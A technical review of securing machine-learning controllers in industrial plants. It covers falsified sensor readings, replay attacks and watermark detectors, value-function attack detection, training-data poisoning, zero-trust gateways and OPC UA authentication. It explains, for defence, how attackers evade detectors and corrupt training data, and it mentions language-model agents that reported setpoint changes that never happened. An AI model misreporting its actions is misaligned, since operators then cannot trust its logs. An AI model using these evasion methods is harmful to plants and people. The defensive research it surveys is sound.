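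When the changes were kept within a carefully chosen limit, the false readings had statistically the same distribution as the real ones but still did significant harm. The jumps from one reading to the next did differ, so a defender can check them. Broda-Milian and colleagues also found that the effect on a controller with a fixed list of actions was only about a quarter of that on one that could choose any value in a range.

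Attackers do not always need a copy of the model. In the same study, an attacker trained a stand-in model on recorded readings and commands and used it to develop the attack, which worked but required larger changes to the readings. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that needs only recordings of the task being done safely, which may come from a different controller.

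Models that only predict are vulnerable as well. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) examines fast models that stand in for detailed simulations of heat and coolant flow in nuclear plants. Changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the type of model. A controller or operator who relied on those predictions could then make a bad decision even if every live sensor worked properly.

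### Replayed measurements and watermarks

An attacker can avoid these calculations by replaying old measurements. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) points out that replayed measurements can remain plausible after the plant has deviated from its intended behavior.

Many detectors predict each reading from the previous reading and command, and raise an alarm if the error is too large. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) explains why a replay of recorded readings can pass this test. Suppose an attacker records a motor's readings during steady running on Monday and replays them during steady running on Thursday. The control model receives Monday's readings and issues roughly Monday's commands. Because the readings and commands still match, the prediction errors look normal. Meanwhile, the attacker can send the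 motor different commands.

A watermark breaks the match. The controller adds a small random variation to each command, which the attacker cannot predict, and the detector checks that this variation reappears in the measurements. Monday's recording contains the response to Monday's variation, while the detector on Thursday expects the response to Thursday's. For a single reading, the variance of the prediction error (the square of its typical size) becomes approximately

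$$S = Q + H^2\,(U_{\text{old}} + U_{\text{new}})$$

Here $Q$ is the normal variance, $H$ is how strongly a command affects the next reading, and the two $U$ terms are the variances of the old and new watermarks. Suppose the motor's prediction errors are typically 0.5 RPM, the watermark is typically 1 RPM, and the motor follows it fully by the next reading. Then $Q$ is 0.25, $H$ is 1 and each $U$ is 1, so $S$ is 2.25. The typical error under replay is 1.5 RPM, three times the normal size, and a detector should flag this within a few readings. With a watermark of 0.25 RPM, the typical error would rise only to about 0.61 RPM, which takes many more readings to distinguish from chance.

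The drawback is that the watermark also makes the real motor speed vary at random constantly, even when nobody is attacking. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes a watermark as essentially a disturbance acting directly on the plant. A variation of 1 RPM may not matter on a pump, but a similar wobble on a machine tool could spoil the surface of a part.

Aftabi and colleagues reduce this drawback by training a second model to adjust the watermark's strength. It keeps the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthens it when the detector signals a possible replay. They compared training goals on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. When training balanced the goals, detecting a replay took about one step on average. When training rewarded detection alone, detection was immediate, but the tool strayed about 100 times as far from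 its normal motion. When training rewarded only low energy use, the deviation fell to about 6% of the balanced version's, but detection took 34 steps.

In another test, on a real but simple stepper motor, the attacker replayed old position readings while reversing the control signal, and the detector identified the attack with certainty within five samples. The method needs a control loop that already damps small disturbances and a good predictive model of the machine's response, which engineers must fit to normal operating data.

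Some machine-learning controllers cannot add a watermark to their commands. The heating controller in Darmstadt chose among fixed settings, so it could not make small variations in its commands, and the PLC would have had to add them downstream. A watermark also works only against an attacker who cannot reproduce its effect. The feedback mask on the motor bench subtracts only the effect of the attacker's change, so the masked readings would probably still contain the watermark and raise no alarm.

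### Checking measurements against the value function

An attacker with a model of the plant can fabricate measurements that respond to each command, including its watermark. Detecting this requires predicting how the plant should respond, but many models trained by reinforcement learning don't explicitly describe the plant. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead base detection on what such a model has learned about rewards.

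At each step the model receives a reward, which in the pump example might be higher the closer the pressure is to 5 bar. The model tries to maximise the total of present and future rewards, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Q-function, $Q(x,u)$, is the total to expect if the plant is in state $x$, the model takes action $u$, and it chooses the best action at every later step. The value function, $V(x)$, is the total for the best action in state $x$. If both are correct, they satisfy the Bellman equation:

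$$Q(x,u) = \text{average of } \big[\,r + \gamma V(x')\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $x'$ is the next state. A learned Q-function is therefore also an indirect prediction of what the plant will do next. After each step, the detector calculates how far that prediction was off:

$$d = \hat{Q}(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat{V}(x')$$

The hats mark learned estimates. A single $d$ is weak evidence of an attack because plants and rewards are noisy. The detector therefore averages $d$ separately for each state-action pair, excludes pairs with too few samples, and raises an alarm if the largest absolute average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the error in the learned Q-function. Without an attack, the noise cancels in a long average, leaving an error of at most $\varepsilon$ from $\hat{Q}$ plus at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ from $\hat{V}$.

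During an attack, the next states come from the attacker's model of the plant. If that model is wrong, the average reward and future value of the false states differ from those of the true ones. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest such difference, over all combinations of state and action, the minimum value drift, $\Phi_{\min}$. Errors in the learned functions can hide up to $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of the drift, and what is left must still exceed the alarm threshold. Detection is therefore guaranteed, in the long run and with high probability, if

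$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the alarm threshold is $1.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, and the minimum value drift must exceed 1.9 to guarantee an alarm. If the drift is only 1.5, the learned functions' errors could reduce the average to 0.55, and the detector might not raise the alarm. The same errors could also push the average up and trigger it.

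An attacker who interferes only part of the time has less effect on the average, so the required drift is larger. In this example, it rises from 1.9 to 7.6 if a quarter of the readings are false.

The first version of the detector, in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2023), set its threshold partly from an estimate of the attacker's error, which a defender has little way of knowing. The new threshold depends only on the defender's model, though whether the guarantee applies still depends on the attacker's model.

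### How an attacker escapes, and how far the theory is from a plant

The better the attacker knows the plant, the closer the false states come to what the plant would really have done, and the smaller the drift. The model's own error does not change. An attacker whose knowledge of the plant is accurate enough compared with the model can therefore keep every average below the threshold. The attacker can gain this knowledge by eavesdropping, and Rani and Franceschetti prove that counting how often each state follows each action is the best way to keep the drift small.

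The detector also misses some of the attacker's errors. If pressures of 4.9 and 5.1 bar earn the same rewards now and later, falsely reporting one as the other causes no drift. But the condition can also be stricter than detection requires, because it uses the smallest drift while the alarm responds to the largest average. The detector may therefore catch an attacker whose model is right in some states and badly wrong in others.

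To keep the guarantee, the model's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's, and no detector can do better than that. But the learning time in the proof is also proportional to $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which rises from about 9 at $\gamma = 0.4$, the value in the published test, to 3,610 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A controller that has to plan far ahead, as many industrial controllers do, would therefore need about 400 times as much learning to keep the guarantee against the same attacker.

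The test was a simulation with 11 states in a row and three actions: move left, stay or move right. Rewards were highest in the middle. When the model had trained on five times as much data as the attacker, the detector caught the attack. In further simulations, with 1,000 trials for each combination of training times, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was a straight line, as the theory predicts.

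A plant has far more states. Dividing each of ten readings into ten bands would give 10 billion combinations. A model that issues a command every 10 seconds issues about 3 million a year, so it would never encounter most of those combinations, let alone encounter them often enough to average out the noise. Rani and Franceschetti leave plants with continuous readings, and the neural networks that would control them, to future work.

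The guarantee also holds only as the observation time grows without limit, so it does not ensure that an alarm would come before the pipe burst. Pumps wear and filters clog, which changes how the plant responds and could trigger a false alarm. Rani and Franceschetti name such changes as a separate open problem.

### Corrupted training data

False readings can affect the model after an attack ends if the plant stores them and engineers later use them for retraining. An attacker may also alter the stored records directly, which requires no access to the running plant.

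The clearest results come from data-driven control, in which engineers calculate a controller directly from recordings of how a plant responded to test inputs. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker who can rewrite the recorded states can make the design fail whatever method the engineers use. The falsified recordings describe a plant that responds differently from the real one. Any controller of the kind studied that would keep the falsely described plant stable makes the real plant unstable, so small deviations grow instead of dying out. The attacker needs no model of the plant, and the false recordings can be consistent with one another.

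This proof covers linear plants, whose responses are proportional to their inputs, and controllers that calculate each command as a fixed weighted sum of the readings. It does not show that a neural network would fail in the same way. Testing the new controller at low power, or on a simulator built from other data, could reveal the instability before it caused harm.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove that no test of a dataset alone can certify it as clean if an attacker could have altered some of its records. This is because two different plants can leave identical records. For example, an accurate record of a pump delivering 100 litres a minute can look exactly like a falsified record of a pump delivering 110. Knowing that the attacker altered only a few sensors' records doesn't solve the problem, and neither does adding sensors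 whose records are equally exposed. The argument doesn't depend on the training method, so it should also apply to neural networks. A test can still catch a clumsy forgery, but passing it is only weak evidence that the data are clean.

Shinohara and colleagues therefore rely on protected storage. Their controller starts with only the recordings that an attacker could not have altered. It collects live measurements until the plant has responded to a sufficient variety of inputs. It then uses those measurements to reconstruct part of the unprotected recordings and switches to using all the sensors. In principle this restores full performance after a finite time, and it worked in a simulation of an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem. The method requires that the protected sensors be sufficient to work out the plant's whole state and that the live measurements be genuine. They leave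 open how to handle an attacker who falsifies both the archive and the live readings.

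## What does zero trust require before a model may command a plant?

Forged commands worked in the motor example because the PLC accepted any well-formed write from any computer that could reach it. Zero trust is a security design in which the system must explicitly authorise each request and does not treat a computer's place on the network as a reason to trust it. The standard description is NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). NIST wrote it mainly for office and cloud systems, but its rules cover software as well as people, and it lists actuators among the resources they may request access to.

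### A checkpoint in front of the PLC

NIST divides the work between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which sits on the message path and lets the request through or stops it. For the motor, the enforcement point could be a gateway, a small computer through which every message to the PLC must pass. The decision point could be a service on another machine in the plant.

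The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the gateway to open or close the path. These instructions travel separately from the plant's data, so the right to send setpoints doesn't include the right to reconfigure the gateway. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same components to a test model of a power grid.

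The gateway cannot control what happens beyond it. NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point the implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport boarding area, where everyone is trusted because everyone has passed security. In the motor example, the zone contains the PLC, the drive and the cable between them. In the test-bench attack by Mattos and colleagues, the attacker was connected to that cable, so a gateway in front of the PLC would not have stopped the attack. NIST advises moving enforcement points closer to what they protect to keep the zone as small as possible.

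NIST also sets out seven tenets, which it describes as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach.

| NIST tenet | What it could mean for the motor |
|---|---|
| Treat all data sources and computing services as resources | The setpoint tag, the speed reading and the model's server all need access rules |
| Secure all communication, wherever it takes place | The server must prove its identity even on the plant's own network |
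| Grant access per session, with the fewest privileges needed | Permission to write the speed expires and does not extend to starting the motor |
| Decide by a policy that responds to circumstances | The answer may depend on the time, the plant's mode or the server's software version |
| Monitor the condition of every device | A server with a known security flaw may lose its write access |
| Authenticate and authorise before access, and keep re-evaluating | The decision point can end a session early |
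| Collect information and use it to improve security | Refused writes reveal a faulty policy or an intruder's attempts |

### What the checkpoint needs to know

Suppose the model sends a command to raise the setpoint from 1,500 to 1,540 RPM. The value is within the limits on range and step size, so the PLC's own program would accept it from any sender. The gateway also needs to check which model sent the command, from which machine, for which tag and in which operating mode, and how long the authorisation lasts.

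Establishing which model sent a command is hard because a trained model is a file of numbers and cannot store a private key securely. The key that proves identity belongs to the server, or to the software that runs the model, and it still works if an engineer loads a new version or an intruder swaps the file. The plant therefore has to tie the key to the model, for example by having separate software check the file against a signed fingerprint before the server may use the key. A language-model agent may also be acting for a person. NIST treats the requester as a combination of user, application and device, which suggests that an agent working for a trainee should not have rights that the trainee lacks.

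A machine can prove its identity only with a key that no other machine holds, and some manufacturers have got this wrong. Gowdanakatte, Ray and Houmb (2022), in *Attribute Based Access Control Model for Protecting Programmable Logic Controllers*, describe Siemens S7-1500 PLCs that shared a key pair with every other PLC running the same firmware version. Anyone who extracted the private key from one could impersonate the rest. They also describe a key built into Rockwell's engineering software, which an attacker could use to pose as that software. If each machine has its own key, an attacker who steals one can impersonate only that machine, but staff must issue, renew and revoke many more keys.

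The permission should also name the tag. The model's server needs to write the speed setpoint and read the measured speed and pressure. It should not be able to write the limits of 1,200 and 1,650 RPM, even if these are stored in neighbouring tags of the same PLC. If it could, an intruder on the server could raise the upper limit and then the speed setpoint, and the PLC would accept both writes.

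Whether a command is allowed can depend on the plant's operating mode. The gateway can accept a model's command in automatic mode but should refuse the same command once an operator has taken manual control or a technician has begun maintenance. The decision point should read the mode from the PLC or a physical switch rather than from the model's server, which an attacker may control.

The remaining choice is how long a permission should last. NIST calls for access to be granted per session and accepts that the check may have taken place "sometime recently", so the decision point need not approve each of the 360 commands that the model sends in an hour. It can issue a permission that the gateway applies by itself until it expires. The right length is a compromise. If the decision point withdraws a permission but the message never reaches the gateway, the server could send up to 360 more commands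 under a one-hour permission, but only about six under a one-minute permission, provided the gateway also enforces the 10-second interval. Even six steps of 50 RPM cover 300 of the 450 RPM in the permitted range. But with a one-minute permission, the model loses control of the motor whenever the decision point is out of reach for more than a minute.

If all five answers are satisfactory, the gateway logs the command and passes it to the PLC. Determining whether 1,540 RPM is safe at that moment requires a separate check of the command's content.

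### Does the model need to write at all?

A plant can avoid most of these problems by giving the model no write access. CISA and eight other agencies lean toward this approach in guidance they published in December 2025. They ask owners to consider first whether an established technology already meets their needs. Both of their worked examples are models that predict when equipment will need maintenance, and one of the models explicitly has read-only access.

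In the guidance's preferred designs, the plant pushes out the data a model needs or hands it to an intermediary called a broker. The model's computer then has no persistent path into the plant network that an intruder could follow back to the machinery. The strictest version uses a data diode, hardware that lets data through in only one direction, so even an intruder with a stolen key could not use that route to reach the PLC.

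A model that controls a motor must send setpoints into the plant, so an outbound diode alone isn't enough. The owner could run the model inside the control network and use the diode only to export records. Or the model could place each proposed setpoint on an intermediate server, and software inside the plant could collect it, check it and write it to the PLC. No outside computer would then need to open a connection into the plant, although an attacker who controlled the model could still propose harmful values.

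CISA advises limiting active control without a human, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI actively changes control logic, CISA suggests involving a person when the plant crosses a safety threshold, when its state changes, or when evidence from an alternative sensor calls for it. In the motor example, approving every command would mean 8,640 decisions a day, and an operator would soon stop reading them. It would be more practical to let the model choose any speed between, say, 1,450 and 1,550 RPM and require approval only outside that range.

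The agencies also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, distinct from those of ordinary machines and users. Otherwise, an investigator who finds that the server changed the speed cannot tell whether the model, a maintenance script or a remote engineer did it. At the Fadhili gas plant, each of Yokogawa's agents would need its own identity and list of tags. Software outside the model should write the log, because the language-model agents in Joo and Kim's air-conditioning experiment reported setpoint changes that never happened.

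CISA's firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. Deciding whether to bypass an interlock is clearly a safety decision, but choosing a humidity within fixed limits, as Joo and Kim's agents did, probably is not, as long as the limits and interlocks work independently of the model. Language models have improved considerably since the guidance appeared, but the false reports in Joo and Kim's experiment date from 2026, so the concern still applies.

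### The case for letting the model act

At ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, a reinforcement-learning model has been in routine closed-loop control of a distillation column for more than four years, acting without a person approving each step. Operators at the Yokkaichi plant used to adjust two valves on the column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible, which conventional automation had failed to do. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the model ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the first year of model control, the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control, despite seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C.

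Requiring approval for every move might have reduced this benefit. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain that a person cannot operate both valves at once and that the model sometimes makes moves no human would think of. During the 35 days, nervous operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. Their unease also matters for security, because if a model's normal moves already look strange, an operator may not recognise a forged one and may have little basis for approving or rejecting either.

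After training the model on a simulator, ENEOS had operators review the model's recommendations for six months and enter the accepted settings by hand. The model then took direct control within rule-based limits, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators can still stop it and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said the model was never the only safety barrier. This arrangement is closer to the December guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests, because the agencies advise limiting active control but do not rule it out.

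Neither account is independent, because Yokogawa sells the system and sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 40% saving is relative to manual operation, so a better conventional controller might have achieved part of it. The years of smooth running are good evidence that a learned controller can be reliable, but they don't show that it can withstand an attack, which neither account discusses. The model sets the valves directly, so only the limits, interlocks and other protections could stop a command forged in its name from affecting the column.

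### Why office security does not transfer

The US government's main advice on zero trust for plants is CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. It says that applying office IT methods wholesale to operational technology is neither reasonable nor feasible.

An office can usually tolerate a refused login or a restart after an update, but plant equipment often runs continuously and stays in service for decades. Some of it cannot keep useful logs or run security software, and even an ordinary network scan for weak points may knock an old device offline. The April guide therefore recommends that changes to zero-trust policies go through the same formal review as other plant changes, including engineering and safety checks. Without that review, a security team that tightened the gateway's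 rules could cut off the model when nobody was ready to take over.

The guide recommends dividing networks finely, down to separate read and write permissions for individual tags in a PLC. Many older PLCs can't enforce such permissions, so a gateway that can parse the industrial protocol has to enforce them instead. A firewall that only identifies Modbus traffic from an approved server can't distinguish a write to the speed setpoint from a write to the speed limit.

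CISA also tells owners not to connect the identity systems of office and plant directly. Intruders such as the Volt Typhoon group have stolen credentials from Active Directory, Microsoft's account-management system. If office and plant share accounts, stolen credentials can give access to both. A machine-learning controller makes the separation harder to maintain because data scientists may train the model on office computers before engineers install it in the plant. Permission to submit a new version of the model should not include an account that can write to the PLC.

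The April guide requires emergency access. If the decision point fails or wrongly refuses a command, an operator must still be able to slow the motor. One solution is a "break-glass" account, which bypasses the normal restrictions for a short time and leaves a detailed audit record. Only people should have such an account, because the model's software could otherwise use it to bypass the gateway whenever the gateway refused a command.

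Other privileged access should be "just in time", meaning the system grants it only when someone needs it and withdraws it soon afterwards. Plants already give suppliers this kind of access for remote maintenance. It would also suit an engineer who has to load a new model or change the speed limits. It suits setpoints less well, because the model writes them all day.

The guide recommends that each part of the network be able to keep running without outside help. A decision point in the cloud would conflict with this, since an internet failure could disconnect the model from a working motor. To protect messages, the guide generally prioritizes signing over encryption.

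### How proposed designs divide up control

In *A Zero Trust approach for the cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems*, Zanasi, Magnanini and colleagues (2022) give every device its own network segment. All messages between devices pass through a firewall, which holds them while an algorithm decides whether to let them through. The algorithm uses the user's role, the time of day and known vulnerabilities in the sending machine. It then compares a trust score with a threshold that depends on the circumstances and on what the user wants to reach. In a small test with one PLC and a few virtual machines, the firewall blocked Modbus commands from a compromised office computer. The mechanism can therefore work, but Zanasi and colleagues do not report how long the checks took or how often the firewall refused genuine commands.

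A machine-learning controller would fit this design awkwardly. Tests based on two-factor logins and working hours suit employees but not a server that writes setpoints all night. The trust score is a bigger problem. A newly published vulnerability in the server's operating system may lower the score below the threshold, and the model may lose control of the motor although nothing in the plant has changed. The design also conflicts with the 2026 guide because it uses one login system for office and plant and actively scans devices that request access, which would be risky with old equipment.

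Gowdanakatte and colleagues put a gateway in front of the PLC and base its access decisions on the user, the device, the time, the place, the requested operation and the state of the PLC. In their example, users can open a connection only from a registered computer on the company's network during set hours. Only an engineer or administrator may write to the PLC's memory, and only while the PLC is stopped. This rule makes sense for program changes, but it would block a machine-learning controller, which has to write setpoints while the plant is running. The policy would need separate rules for setpoint tags and program memory.

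Gowdanakatte and colleagues' gateway recognises a computer by the serial number of its hard disk. A serial number is not a secret, so an intruder who learns it may be able to imitate the computer. A private key kept in protected hardware would be stronger evidence. The researchers analysed on paper how the gateway would stop known attacks and left a test bed for later. They assumed that nobody could tamper with the gateway and that its connection to the PLC was already safe, so their analysis does not cover the last part of the link.

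Any such gateway becomes critical equipment. *Prezta* (2026) notes that all traffic to the plant's devices has to pass through it, so a company typically needs one at every site to keep working when the outside connection fails. A plant that depends on the model would also need a spare gateway or a fallback controller in case the gateway itself fails.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a language-model assistant with four access levels, ranging from giving advice to loading code into the PLC. At level two, the model writes PLC code when the engineer asks for it, but only displays it on the screen. At level three, the engineer has the code compiled, which translates it into a form the PLC can run and reveals certain errors. The model cannot move up a level by itself, and the engineer has to confirm the final step.

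The value of that confirmation depends on what the engineer knows when giving it. Code that compiles can still move the wrong part. In the demonstration, the researchers had to tell the model where the sorting machine's disc magazines and actuators were, because the list of signals did not include their locations. They have tried the system on only one demonstration plant and have not yet measured how well it performs.

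A plant could combine the four levels, which control how a change gets approved, with per-tag permissions that limit what the change can affect. It could also apply the levels to setpoints, much as ENEOS did when it began with recommendations and moved to direct control six months later.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

Most of this advice is voluntary, as the December guidance states. NIST's architecture does not bind private plants either, although Zanasi and colleagues note that a 2022 US government memorandum made zero trust mandatory for federal agencies. ISA/IEC 62443, the main international series of industrial security standards, is also voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. CISA aligned its April guide with this series.

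The European Union's Machinery Regulation becomes binding for new machines on 20 January 2027 and needs no national legislation to take effect, according to Murphy (2026) in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old and new rules. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 must comply with the old directive, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Many plants will therefore run machines built to the old rules for years.

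Section 1.1.9 of the regulation covers protection against corruption, meaning tampering with software or data. Nemko Digital, which advises companies on compliance, says that connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation and that manufacturers must protect control systems and software from unauthorised changes. A server that sends setpoints to a machine seems to count as a connected device. The Cyber Resilience Act, a broader EU law on the security of digital products, applies in full from 11 December 2027.

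The regulation prescribes the result but lets the manufacturer choose the method. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* points to two standards, EN 50742 on protection against corruption and IEC 62443-4-2 on the security of individual components. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that EN 50742 has reached its final draft, so manufacturers may have to meet the legal requirement before they can rely on the finished standard.

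The European Union has more specific rules for mobile machines under remote control, which must respond only to signals from the intended control units and stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. In effect, this requires authentic commands and a heartbeat signal. The rule does not cover a fixed pump or furnace, where an immediate stop may be more dangerous than continuing to run.

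## How do authenticated and encrypted channels protect the link?

A machine will obey only its intended controller if nobody else can produce a message it will accept. In the motor example, this requires adding a counter and a message authentication code (MAC) to each command.

### Building a protected command

On Thursday the motor is running at 1,560 RPM and the model wants 1,540. Its server writes a message that names the PLC, the setpoint tag and the new value, then adds a counter that rises by one with every command. The model sends 8,640 commands a day, so a counter that stood at 12,000 on Monday stands at 37,920 three days later, and the new command gets 37,921. The server computes a code over all of this with the secret key $K$ that it shares with the PLC:

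$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{PLC name},\ \text{tag},\ 1540,\ 37921)$$

It then sends the message, the counter and $t$. Anyone on the network may read them, because only $K$ is secret.

The PLC recomputes the code from what it received and discards the message if the two codes differ. If they match, it rejects the message unless the counter is higher than 37,920, the last one it accepted. If the message passes both checks, the PLC applies its limits on range and step size, writes the setpoint and stores 37,921 as the latest counter.

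The PLC must check the code before it stores the counter. Otherwise, an attacker could send a message with an invalid code and a counter of four billion, and the PLC would then reject the model's genuine commands as old. The code must also cover everything that determines the command's effect, including the PLC's name. If it left out the name and two PLCs shared a key, an attacker could redirect a command from one motor to another.

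| What reaches the PLC | Code | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's command for 1,540 RPM, number 37,921 | Correct | New | Accepted |
| The same command, altered to 1,590 RPM | Wrong | Not checked | Refused |
| A forged command from a visitor's laptop | Wrong | Not checked | Refused |
| Monday's command for 1,600 RPM, number 12,000 | Correct | Old | Refused |
| Monday's command, renumbered 37,922 | Wrong | Not checked | Refused |
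| A genuine command, number 37,922, held back for 30 seconds | Correct | New | Accepted |
| A command for 1,590 RPM made with a stolen key | Correct | New | Accepted |

The delayed command gets through because the counter shows the order of commands but not their age. An attacker who delays every command by 30 seconds keeps them in order but can still make the pressure swing up and down. To prevent this, the server can add an expiry time to the message, covered by the same authentication code. The PLC then needs a reliable clock, and an attacker who can set that clock back can make expired commands valid again.

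Dropped commands leave a gap in the sequence numbers. If the attacker removes commands 37,922 and 37,923, which would have slowed the motor, the PLC can detect that two are missing when 37,924 arrives. It can accept the new command and raise an alarm, or it can refuse to continue. If the attacker drops every command, there is no gap to detect, so the PLC also needs a time limit or a heartbeat.

A PLC that lost its counter in a power failure would accept an old command if it were sent again. To prevent this, the PLC can keep the counter in non-volatile memory, or the two machines can agree on a new key for each connection, so that codes from earlier connections are no longer valid.

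Measurements sent back to the model need the same protection, or an attacker could still feed it altered readings. They should also have their own key, because if both directions shared one, an attacker might be able to send one of the PLC's messages back to it as a command.

### When a MAC is not enough

A MAC is enough to identify the sender when only two machines share the key, because any valid command that the PLC did not create must have come from the other machine. When more machines share the key, any of them could have sent the message. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-2* (2025), the security part of the OPC UA standard, gives the example of a controller that sends readings to three operator screens under one shared key. An intruder who takes over one screen can send the other two false readings that they cannot distinguish from the controller's. One remedy is to use a separate key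 for each screen.

A digital signature avoids this problem because the machines that check it cannot forge one. It also makes a log more useful after an accident. The PLC holds the shared MAC key, so an intruder on the PLC could have forged any entry protected only by a MAC.

Signatures add data to each message as well as computation. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, 16 times the combined size of the two numbers that the PLC on the motor bench sends to the drive every 2 milliseconds. Industrial protocols therefore tend to use signatures when they open a connection and MACs for the messages that follow.

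The OPC Foundation's terminology can obscure this difference because it uses "signature" for both kinds of code. The Foundation also lists signing as a defence against a sender who later denies having sent a message. But OPC UA protects ordinary client-server messages with keys that both ends can derive, so the PLC can rely on the codes, but they would be weak evidence to an outsider of who sent a message. A plant that wants stronger proof should have the model's server sign its commands separately.

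### How OPC UA opens a secure channel

Before sending setpoints over OPC UA, the model's computer requests a list of the security options the PLC offers and receives the PLC's certificate. Nothing protects this exchange, so an attacker could delete the stronger options from the list. To detect this, the model's computer requests the list again once it has a secure connection and disconnects if the two versions differ.

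Next, it sends a request with its certificate and a random nonce. With RSA, the older of the two families of public-key cryptography that OPC UA supports, it signs the request with its private key and encrypts the nonce with the PLC's public key. The PLC checks the certificate and signature, then returns its own nonce in the same way.

Both machines now calculate the same keys from the two nonces. The method, set out in the OPC Foundation's *OPC UA Secure Conversation*, uses HMAC, a widely used kind of MAC. With $N_M$ as the nonce from the model's computer and $N_P$ as the nonce from the PLC, the keys for the model's commands come from

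$$\mathrm{HMAC}_{N_P}(A_1 + N_M),\quad \mathrm{HMAC}_{N_P}(A_2 + N_M),\ \dots$$

where $A_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}_{N_P}(N_M)$, $A_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}_{N_P}(A_1)$, and the plus sign means joining two strings. The machines continue until they have enough bytes and cut the result into a signing key, an encryption key and a starting value for the encryption. For messages from the PLC, the two nonces swap places. Because each machine contributes a new nonce, a recording from an earlier channel produces the wrong codes.

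The newer family uses elliptic curves. Each machine makes a temporary key pair for the channel, and the machines use these pairs to derive a shared secret. Unlike the RSA version, this guarantees that an eavesdropper who later steals the machines' permanent keys can't decrypt old recordings.

Each message then carries a counter that must rise by exactly one. The PLC first checks that it recognizes the channel, and it must not interpret the contents until it has decrypted the message and verified the authentication code and the counter. If any check fails, it closes the channel. An attacker who removes only the commands that slow the motor therefore causes a visible disconnection, but can keep the model offline by doing this repeatedly.

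The 32-bit counter would last more than 1,300 years at one command every 10 seconds, but only 99 days at 500 messages a second. The machines must replace the keys before any number repeats. The OPC Foundation expects them to do so at least every two hours in a typical connection.

These protections depend on nonces that nobody can guess. A PC can gather randomness from many sources, but identical embedded devices may have little more than the time and a network address to draw on at startup. The OPC Foundation advises makers to add a hardware source of randomness, or at least to generate a device's certificate on another machine.

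### Who vouches for a certificate?

A valid signature on the opening request shows only that the sender holds the certificate's private key. The PLC must also check the certificate against a trust list that an administrator maintains.

In the simplest arrangement, each machine signs its own certificate, and the administrator copies it to every machine that should accept it. With 20 client computers and 50 PLCs that all communicate, this means 2,000 copies, and the administrator must repeat the work whenever certificates expire. Alternatively, a company certificate authority can sign all 70 certificates. The administrator then installs the authority's public key once on each machine and can withdraw a stolen certificate by publishing a revocation list.

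The OPC Foundation advises against using a commercial certificate authority for this. A PLC that trusted every certificate from such an authority would let an outside company decide who may connect. A company's own authority has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. If the PLC accepts any certificate from that authority, both the model and the canteen's stock-control software can open a channel, so the PLC still needs permissions for individual tags to distinguish between them.

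### Is it worth encrypting a setpoint?

OPC UA offers three security modes: no security, signing only, and signing with encryption. Signing alone leaves the contents readable, so monitoring equipment can inspect them. Of the attacks the OPC Foundation analyses, only eavesdropping and attempts to identify a server's make and version require encryption. Signing counters the rest, although it cannot keep messages flowing if someone blocks the network.

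CISA reaches a similar conclusion for plants in general in its April 2026 guide. Most OT networks have neither authentication nor encryption, and an owner who can't add everything at once should usually start with integrity and authentication, because changing a motor's speed can do damage, while knowing that it runs at 1,540 RPM rarely helps an outsider much. Encryption may also add delay and complexity to a safety-critical system.

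If a certificate expires, signing messages without encrypting them keeps the plant running only if the PLC still executes commands whose signatures it can no longer verify, in which case it will also accept forgeries. This makes the guide's case for signatures less convincing, since CISA considers them safer than full encryption on the grounds that an expired certificate will not stop operations if messages remain readable. In OPC UA, signing alone does not avoid the problem, because both secure modes open the channel with the same certificates.

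The guide still calls for encryption wherever data enter or leave the control network, especially over telephone lines between sites or a supplier's remote connection. Inside the plant, it gives priority to encrypting the parts of a message that reveal its purpose, such as the function code and the memory address. It treats rapidly changing process values as less sensitive and often not worth the computation needed to encrypt them.

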